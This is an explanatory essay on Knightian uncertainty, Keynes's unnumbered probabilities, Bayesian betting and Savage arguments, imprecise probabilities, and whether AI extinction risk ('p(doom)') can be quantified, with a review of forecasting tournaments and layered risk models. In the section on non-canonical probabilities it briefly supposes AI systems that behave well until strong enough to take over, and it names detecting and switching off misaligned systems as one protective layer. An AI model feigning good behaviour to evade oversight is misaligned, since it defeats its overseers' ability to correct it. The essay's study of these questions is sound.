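# Knightian uncertainty and whether AI risk can be given probabilities

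## What Knight and Keynes meant by uncertainty

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome whose probability nobody can measure, because there is no group of similar cases to measure it from. The American economist Frank Knight described it in 1921 and contrasted it with risk, where people can measure or calculate the probability. In the same year the British economist John Maynard Keynes published a theory in which many probabilities have no numerical value. Economists and philosophers have argued about both ideas ever since, and the argument now bears on whether the chance of an AI catastrophe can be given a number, such as 10%, or whether no such number exists.

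In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The software engineer Jake Gold objected the following week in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He wrote that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that the number wasn't based on any data, model or observations. Gold agreed that the dangers are serious and wanted people to warn about them without the figure.

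Such a figure is called p(doom). It is a person's subjective probability (a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1) that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time spans vary. Some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The estimates vary even more, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Harford (2026) quotes in *The problem with P(doom)*, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Both parts of his remark are consistent with Knight's account.

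### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted probability judgements by how a person arrives at them. Some come from calculation alone, and Knight called these a priori. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect knows that each face has one chance in six, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find this out. Games of chance allow this kind of calculation, but Knight thought business practically never does.

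Statistical probabilities come from counting. No one can deduce from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn down next year, or how many bottles will burst in a champagne maker's cellar, but people can estimate both from past records. These estimates let people pool their losses. Suppose one house in 500 burns down each year. A single owner loses either the house or nothing. A company that insures 50,000 houses expects about 100 fires a year, and if the fires are independent, it will see between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. It can therefore charge each owner the average loss plus its expenses, and the owner pays a small yearly bill instead of risking ruin. The champagne maker doesn't need an insurer, because the cellar holds so many bottles that nearly the same proportion bursts every time. The maker can include the breakage in the price as a regular cost.

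Knight's remaining kind is the estimate, where there is no valid basis for grouping cases together. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory can measure some of the factors, but the final answer is a judgement, and too few other decisions are similar enough to tabulate how often such judgements are wrong. One could count all factory expansions and see how many were profitable. Knight admitted that anyone can form a class by being loose enough about similarity, but found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. Without a reliable proportion, an insurer has no basis for setting a premium, so the manufacturer bears the possible loss.

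Knight needed this distinction to explain why profit exists. Competition turns measurable losses into ordinary costs and drives prices down to cost. An entrepreneur's profit or loss therefore comes from paying for labour and materials in advance, based on an estimate that nobody could insure.

### What Knight did not say

In the next chapter, Knight called the measurable category "risk" and the unmeasurable one "uncertainty". He added that one could also call them objective and subjective probability, which fits poorly with how people usually report him. The textbook version, which Dillow (2026) repeats in *On ambiguity*, is that we know the probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, go further and credit Knight with a kind of uncertainty in which one can list the events but cannot assign probabilities to them.

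Knight thought that people assign probabilities all the time. He also thought that risk and uncertainty differ in degree, and that most questions lie somewhere between the two extremes. No two insured houses are exactly alike, and there is probably no judgement so unique that a person has nothing to compare it with.

Knight's manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out and also how far to trust that estimate. The manufacturer's decision depends as much on the second estimate as on the first. Knight disagreed here with the economist Irving Fisher, who recognised only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. At one point Knight treats the final degree of uncertainty as the product of the two estimates. This is only approximate, because a full calculation would also include the chance of success if the first estimate is wrong. But he was right that two people who both say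 10% can have good reason to act differently if only one of them trusts the figure.

Knight also gives the example of an urn containing red and black balls. One person knows that there are three red balls for every black one, and another knows only that both colours are present. Knight says that if the second person has to bet, they must act as if the colours were equally likely (though Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn whose mixture they know). Treating the alternatives as equally likely won't produce a p(doom), because "doom" and "no doom" aren't a natural pair of alternatives in the way that two colours are. It gives doom a probability of a half, but if someone splits doom into two varieties and treats all three alternatives as equally likely, the probability of doom rises to two thirds.

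Knight's discussion of single cases matters most for AI. He wrote that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether anyone can measure the probability. The person expresses the estimate as a number of successes in a given number of trials and feels the same way about it as about any other probability. Knight then qualified this. If someone can really calculate the odds, it doesn't matter how unique the case is, because a gambler who knows the odds can rely on them while spreading bets over many different games. A person's own judgements also form a kind of group, in which errors tend to cancel out over a lifetime. For both reasons, a sensible person seldom treats a decision as wholly isolated. The one exception Knight allowed is a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at risk. He also thought that a person's attitude should depend on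 the size of the stakes and the likelihood of facing similar ones again, as well as on the probability.

Knight held that when a case is isolated, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Human extinction is about as isolated as a case can be, since nobody could average it out against later ones. So a critic can't rule out using a probability of extinction in a decision just by calling the risk Knightian uncertainty.

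Gold can draw on another part of Knight's argument, his diagnosis of the problem. An estimate has the same form as a measured probability, a fraction between 0 and 1, and Knight called it "fatally misleading" to speak as if there were an objective probability that a judgement is correct. Listeners are most at risk of being misled because, as Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, people who hear an expert name a percentage assume that it came from a well-understood procedure, as it does in a rain forecast or the odds for an operation. People who give a p(doom) therefore have good reason to say that it is an estimate and how far they trust it, but this is not a reason to have no estimate.

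### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) gives the critic rather more support. Keynes treats a probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He wrote *a/h = α* to mean that knowing the evidence *h* justifies a degree of belief *α* in the conclusion *a*. A proposition is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a town is three miles away only relative to some other place. Given the evidence, logic determines what degree of belief is rational, regardless of how anyone feels. On this view, "the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%" is incomplete until the speaker specifies the evidence, and Yampolskiy and LeCun contradict each other only if they are arguing from the same evidence.

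A degree of belief also doesn't have to be a number. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a price on almost anything, but they could do this without knowing the exact probability, because they only needed a premium that was higher than the risk. In August 1912 Lloyd's quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% against William Taft and 20% against Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal cover against all three was certain of a 10% profit, whatever their real chances were. When a ship called the *Waratah* disappeared off South Africa, the rate for reinsuring it moved from 75% to 83% to 78% as search vessels sailed and unidentified wreckage turned up. Keynes examined these prices and could not believe that reason alone had fixed them.

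Keynes found a better example in a lawsuit over a newspaper beauty contest. The plaintiff was one of 50 finalists for 12 prizes and had missed her appointment with the contest judge through the organiser's fault. An appeal judge put the average finalist's chance at about one in four, but he reached that figure by ignoring part of the evidence. This finalist had come first in her district, which improved her chances by an amount nobody could state, and the result depended on one man's taste. Picking a reference class (the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a frequency) can also mean ignoring evidence, including with the classes proposed for AI catastrophe.

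Sometimes we can rank two probabilities without measuring either. A thunderstorm makes it less likely that a walker will get home alive, though by no definite amount. Keynes argued that sometimes we can't even rank them. Someone going out might see that the barometer is high, which suggests fine weather, but that the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to say that on some occasions rain is not more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. In his view, whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary, and it is rational to choose on a whim and waste no time on the debate.

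Hubinger claimed that the chance is *more* than 10%, which is easier to defend on Keynes's terms than an exact figure. A probability that has no number can still be higher or lower than one that does. But it may also be impossible to rank the chance of an AI catastrophe against 10%. Keynes put the burden of proof on whoever asserts a ranking, and conceded that his rules for establishing one all rest at some point on direct judgement. So Hubinger would have to justify the ranking to Gold, and the justification would rest on a judgement that Gold might not share.

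Keynes also distinguished how high a probability is from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the weight of evidence. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing white is one half from either urn, but the argument about the first has more weight. Weight comes close to Knight's second estimate, though Keynes insisted that it is not the probability that a probability is correct. He was unsure how useful it was. Anyone with little evidence should usually look for more before acting, but he knew of no principle for deciding when the search stops being worth the trouble. Weight does at least describe what is odd about p(doom). A 10% chance of extinction is as high as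 a 10% chance of a house fire taken from long records, but the extinction estimate has hardly any weight.

Keynes (1937) put the matter more bluntly in *The General Theory of Employment*. He said that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability in these cases, and that "we simply do not know."

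This passage strongly supports critics of p(doom), and one of its examples is a question about new technology. But the war came in 1939, so an incalculable probability need not be small, and it is a mistake to conclude that we needn't worry about a risk because nobody can calculate it. Keynes also said that we have to act anyway, and that we therefore behave as if we had added up the good and bad prospects, each multiplied by its probability. He was critical of how people do this. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices sum up future prospects correctly, and that the majority knows better than they do. The resulting opinions are conventions that can collapse without warning, which should worry anyone whose p(doom) is 10% mainly because other people's is.

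### When nobody can list the outcomes

Knight's manufacturer knows roughly what could happen, since the expansion will either pay or not. In a harder situation, people can't even list the possible outcomes. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this "radical uncertainty", and Carpenter and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI systems present it. They compare AI with drug regulation, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but knows what liver damage is and how to look for it. Many of the harms that AI could do have never happened and nobody has thought of them, so it is hard to assign probabilities across all the possible outcomes. Knight touched on this when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement.

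How much this weakens a p(doom) estimate depends on how the speaker arrived at it. "Every human is dead by 2036" either happens or doesn't, so the list of outcomes is complete, but nobody can list all the ways it could happen. Someone who adds up the probabilities of separate routes to extinction will leave out the routes no one has imagined, and the total will be too low even if every probability is correct. If doom also covers any "comparable catastrophe", the list of outcomes is no longer clear either.

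Three questions are enough to sort most cases.

1. Can we list the possible outcomes? If we can't, the uncertainty is radical, and we need to define the question better before asking for a probability.
2. Are there enough similar cases to count? If there are, as with house fires, this is risk in Knight's sense.
3. If there are no similar cases, is there a model that we have good reason to trust? A perfect die has one, and so does an asteroid on a well-measured orbit, even if nothing like it has ever hit the Earth. This is also risk. Without a model or similar cases, we have Knightian uncertainty.

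Human extinction from AI by a stated date is uncertainty by Knight's definition. It has never happened, so there are no cases to count directly, and no model has a record of predicting it. Any probability given for it is, in Knight's terms, an estimate.

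## Whether a rational person must have a probability

Bayesians can accept that a p(doom) is only an estimate without seeing that as a problem. They hold that a rational person has a degree of belief in any claim they understand. These degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, and the person updates them on new evidence using Bayes' rule. On this view, Knight's distinction is about how someone arrived at a probability, and a rational person has one even without past cases, such as house fires, to count. The best-known argument for this view is about bets.

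### Reading a belief off a bet

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, partly as a reply to Keynes. Keynes had equated the degree of a probability with the degree of belief it justifies, and Ramsey objected that this makes no simple sense if some probabilities have no numbers. He proposed starting with a person's belief and measuring it by the odds they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) quotes his slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", by which he meant that there are no objective probabilities, only the rates at which people are willing to bet.

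A person's degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow can be measured with a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If the person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at a price of $30, their degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

Suppose someone's price is $60 for the rain ticket and $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $115. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer gets $100 back and loses $15 whatever the weather. If the prices were $60 and $30, the bookmaker would buy both tickets for $90 and collect $100. Only prices that add up to $100 avoid a sure loss, which is the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. A similar argument supports the rule for adding the probabilities of events that can't both happen. Someone in 1912 might have priced a ticket on Wilson at $40, one on Taft at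 $20, and one on "Wilson or Taft" at $70. A bookmaker could sell them the joint ticket, buy the separate ones for $60 and keep $10, because the payouts cancel.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call a person's prices coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Prices that obey the rules of probability are always coherent.

This argument is a good reason for a person's probabilities to be consistent, but a weaker reason for having them at all, because it assumes that the person would buy and sell at the same price. Someone who won't pay more than $10 for the rain ticket, or sell it for less than $80, turns down a lot of bets but isn't exposed to a certain loss.

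Beliefs about extinction are also hard to measure with bets. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless even to a buyer who is sure that it will, since nobody will be left to collect. Its price therefore doesn't measure anyone's belief. A loan that the borrower repays only if people are still alive avoids this problem, but its terms also depend on how badly the borrower wants money now.

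### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage did without bookmakers in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting from a person's preferences between options. He described each option by what the person would get from it in every state the world might be in. He then laid down axioms for the preferences. For example, a person can rank any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't prefer C to A.

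He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they had given every event a probability and every outcome a utility (a number for how much they value it), and picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Only one set of probabilities fits the person's preferences. The person doesn't need to have these numbers in mind, and the proof doesn't use past frequencies. So anyone who satisfies the axioms, and has some options whose outcomes depend on whether there is an AI catastrophe, already has a probability for that catastrophe, or p(doom), even if they have never worked it out.

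A critic therefore has to reject an axiom, and one candidate is the ranking axiom, which requires a person either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. But people can also be undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) includes a test that distinguishes indecision from indifference. If a small bonus is added to one option, an indifferent person will now prefer it, but an undecided person may still be undecided.

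Critics have argued more about the sure-thing principle. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out who wins. More exactly, if two options give the same result whenever some event happens, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that shared result is.

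The proof also needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for frontier AI. Carpenter and colleagues propose to fill the list by systematically writing and refining catastrophe scenarios, a process they call dark speculation. An analyst could add "something nobody has thought of" as a state and give it a probability. But Savage's method requires knowing what each option, such as a pause in AI development, would lead to in that state, which nobody can know. So the missing states are a bigger problem for deciding what to do about AI than for estimating the probability that humans will be alive in 2036.

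### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg found choices that seem reasonable but break the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is black or yellow, or $100 if it is red or yellow?

Many people choose red in the first case, and black or yellow in the second. Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring the bet on red to the bet on black means *r* > *b*. Preferring the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both. Caution about risk can't explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing.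 The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 for yellow added to each bet, which by the sure-thing principle should make no difference.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described these choices as deliberate and orderly, and thought that many reasonable people do not wish to conform to Savage's axioms. The pattern has appeared in many experiments, but some, including the one in Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve's *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, suggest that it is rarer than people usually suppose. The important question is whether someone who makes both choices, and sticks to them after seeing the algebra, has made a mistake, and the number of people who choose this way wouldn't settle that.

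In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule, maxmin expected utility, that permits both choices. It uses an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, black has anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The rule is to find each option's lowest expected value over the whole set and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If we treat utility as equal to dollars, the results are as follows.

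| Bet that pays $100 | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |

A maxmin chooser takes red in the first case and black or yellow in the second, just as Ellsberg's people do.

An imprecise probability can also capture some of what Keynes meant by weight. Single numbers don't distinguish his two urns, but ranges can, because the probability of drawing white can be exactly a half for the urn with the even mixture and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the urn with the unknown mixture. But the width of a range isn't a reliable measure of weight. If two equally good witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, the range is wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

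The decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that uses a fair coin. In the first plan, you get the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black or yellow if it lands tails, which are the two bets that people prefer. In the second plan, you get the bet on black on heads and the bet on red or yellow on tails. Someone who prefers each bet in the first plan to its counterpart in the second should presumably prefer the first plan. But whatever the colour of the ball, exactly one of the two bets in each plan wins, so both plans pay $100 with probability one half.

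A maxmin chooser can agree that Raiffa's two plans are equally good but deny that preferring each part of a plan means preferring the whole. The bets on black and on red or yellow both have unknown odds, but the unknown parts cancel out when the bets are combined. Raiffa's step from the parts to the whole is very close to the sure-thing principle, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects that principle.

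### Elga's two bets

A later Bayesian argument is about choices made in sequence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would say the evidence supports no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would still have an exact probability, because people with ranges have no acceptable way of making a series of choices.

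Let *H* be any claim with that range. A person is told in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between. Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if *H* is false. Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if *H* is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it can't be rational to refuse both.

Someone with a single probability *p* never refuses both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one bet is always favorable. A maxmin chooser judges a bet by its lowest expected value, which over the range from 10% to 80% is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. A maxmin chooser who considers each bet by itself therefore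 refuses both, and gives up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

Elga originally counted maxmin among the rules that fail this test. He withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He had overlooked that the chooser knows bet B is coming. Someone who has taken bet A will also take bet B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5. Someone who has refused bet A will refuse bet B too and end up with nothing. So the choice at the start is between $5 and $0, and a maxmin chooser who looks ahead takes both bets. Chandler makes the related point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the value of the first bet has to include what the person expects to do about the second.

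Looser rules for imprecise probabilities may still allow a person to refuse both bets, and their defenders disagree about how bad that is. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In July 2026, Grilo (2026) recommended Elga's paper to an online forum in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Michael St Jules replied that a person with a range should take bet A to rule out ending up with neither. Grilo objected that a range is supposed to leave bet A optional. St Jules answered that bet A is optional if it is the only bet on offer, but here it isn't. This seems right, since whether it is sensible to take a bet often depends on which others are available.

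However, Elga notes that maxmin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a friend takes a yes-or-no question you know nothing about, writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin and offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Its expected value is $2.50, so you accept. But suppose that before deciding, you see that the coin shows "yes". It has landed heads only if the true answer is yes, and your probability for that is anything from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of the bet is now −$10, so you refuse. You would also refuse if you saw "no". A maxmin chooser would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look at the coin.

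A person with a single probability never has a reason to turn down free information, which is a real advantage. Whether that advantage justifies adopting an arbitrary number is a matter of judgement, and neither the betting argument nor Savage's theorem settles it for someone who rejects their assumptions. So critics of p(doom) can rationally refuse to name a single figure. But it would be a mistake to answer "anywhere from 0 to 1", because a person who starts there can't learn. However strong the evidence, some starting probability in the range leads to each possible final probability, so the range stays the same. A narrower range does change with evidence. For example, if new evidence is twice as likely when *H* is true as when it is false, a range of 1% to 50% becomes roughly 2% to 67%.

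### Coherent people who disagree

Elga doesn't claim that everyone with the same evidence should have the same probability. Coherence restricts only how one person's probabilities fit together, so coherent people can disagree widely. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and no catastrophe 99.9%, while another says 90% and 10%. Both pairs add up to 100%, and nobody could make a Dutch book against either person. Savage's theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair either, since it derives each person's probabilities from that person's own preferences.

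Bayesians usually reply that shared evidence will bring the two people's probabilities together, and it does when cases repeat. Suppose the two disagree in the same way about how often a new machine part will fail. The first person starts as if they had already seen 1 failure in 1,000 trials, and the second as if they had seen 9 failures in 10. They then watch 10,000 trials together, and 500 parts fail. The first person now expects a failure rate of 501 in 11,000, or 4.6%, and the second expects 509 in 10,010, or 5.1%.

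No one can run repeated trials of human extinction, so the evidence has to be indirect. By Bayes's rule, a person multiplies their odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, one person might give a catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and another might give it 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If both agree that some piece of evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, the first moves to about 1% and the second to about 99%. The second person's odds are still about 9,000 times the first's. If they also disagree about the likelihood ratio, they may move in opposite directions.

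*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger argument along these lines. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it about the same value on the same evidence. The chance that an asteroid causes extinction is canonical because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and routine observations narrow the answer. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. If a model that predicts doom and one that predicts safety fit the history of AI equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so everyone keeps the belief they started with.

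Averaging over many models doesn't help much. Suppose one group of models gives a 90% probability of doom and another gives 0.1%. Someone who assigns the first group a weight of 95% arrives at about 86%, while someone who assigns it a weight of 5% arrives at about 5%.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the rival models fit the evidence so far equally well. A reader of *Unprecedented Catastrophes* objected that people on both sides argue from claims about algorithms and economics, which evidence can test. The essayist replied that people can adjust both kinds of model until they predict everything seen so far. That is true of some models, such as one in which AI systems behave well until they are strong enough to take over. Under that model, good behaviour now is no evidence against doom.

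But the essayist goes too far in writing that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting beliefs in place. A model that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year gives only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving that long, so a thousand safe years would count heavily against it. The result holds for models that predict nothing unusual until the catastrophe, but is weaker for any model that makes predictions along the way.

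The essayist's example of evidence that divides people shows the same thing. In it, an AI finds many previously unknown security flaws. One side raises its estimate of the risk because it thinks AI is outrunning human control, and the other lowers its estimate because it expects the scare to lead to regulation. Regulation will then either follow or not, so one side will turn out to have been wrong about it.

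Another argument in the essay is that if doom means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can ever confirm it, because a recovery could still come later. This is a good reason to avoid that definition, but the argument does not apply to the claim "every human is dead by 2036".

The essayist proposes that the two sides name in advance something observable that must come before a catastrophe, and agree on which way it should move their estimates. Without such an agreement, a person can hold a coherent probability of 0.1% or 90% and use it consistently in their own decisions for the rest of their life. To give others a reason to adopt it, they would need something beyond coherence, such as a model that has predicted similar events or a good record of past forecasts.

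## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are made and tested

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) list these three methods in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The methods closely match Knight's statistical probabilities, a priori probabilities and estimates, respectively.

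They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI, and they object to governments using such probabilities. They don't think the probabilities are meaningless, and they don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, or to researchers and companies using them. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 10%" doesn't explain anything unless the forecaster can say where the 10% came from.

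### Counting past cases

Scientists estimate the chance of extinction by an asteroid partly from past impacts. They have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The classes also suggest different probabilities. No technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability. But the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, which suggests a high one if AI becomes much more intelligent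 than we are.

Plenty of data isn't always enough to give a reliable probability of catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become rarer in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because a slight bend in the trend would make it 1,000 times smaller. Physics gives us some reason to trust a similar extension for asteroids.

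Asteroid risk is also easier to estimate because, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, we can first assume that nobody will act and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, since people create the risk and companies also try to make their products controllable. A forecaster can still state what they assume people will do, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. Without such an assumption, though, a p(doom) is partly a forecast of politics.

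Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI is only an extreme case of this problem. Molly Hickman of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, replied that forecasters can do well without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade, their forecast was 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example, but only one, and forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from.

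### Building a model

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into parts. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that assigned probabilities to component failures and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method requires engineers to know in advance roughly how a system can fail. They consider it a poor fit for AI systems, which people use for many purposes in settings nobody can fully specify.

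The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne offer a simpler model in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Technical obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People stop the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- We can detect and switch off the systems that do have such goals.

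Each is a layer of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If the layers fail independently, the probability of doom is the product of their four probabilities of failure.

| Probability that each layer fails | Probability that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

People who agree on the whole model can therefore differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The model doesn't determine which row to use, so the final number still comes from judgement.

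The layers are probably not independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Failures of protective layers can be linked in the same way. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to turn out careful or reckless, and each of four layers fails with probability 0.1 if they are careful and 0.9 if they are reckless. Each layer then has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these chances gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The correct figure is about 33%, the average of 0.01% if the companies are careful and 66% if they are reckless.

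In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) also argues that the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it might first seem, and that any such estimate suffers from option uncertainty and state-space uncertainty. These are decision theorists' usual names for the two problems that Savage's method has with AI, the unknown results of our actions and the incomplete list of states. A gap in the list can make the estimate too high or too low. If there is a fifth layer that fails half the time, 66% drops to 33%. If AI could kill everyone without becoming extremely powerful, for example by helping someone make a pathogen, the estimate is too low.

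We can allow for the chance that a model is wrong, but this requires more guesses. Suppose a model gives a 0.01% chance of doom, and we think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and a 5% chance of doom if it is. The total is about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the two guesses. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no current model supplies a p(doom) by itself. A model is more useful for finding out why people disagree, since someone at 0.01% and someone at 66% can go through its layers and see which ones they disagree about.

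### Asking people for their judgement

The most thorough attempt to collect judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made forecasts and argued about them over four stages. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

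The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon show they were wrong. That may be true, but people who reason coherently can also continue to disagree without this bias if their initial views are far apart.

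Who takes part also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. These graduates had no particular number in mind before they saw the question, though an institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters.

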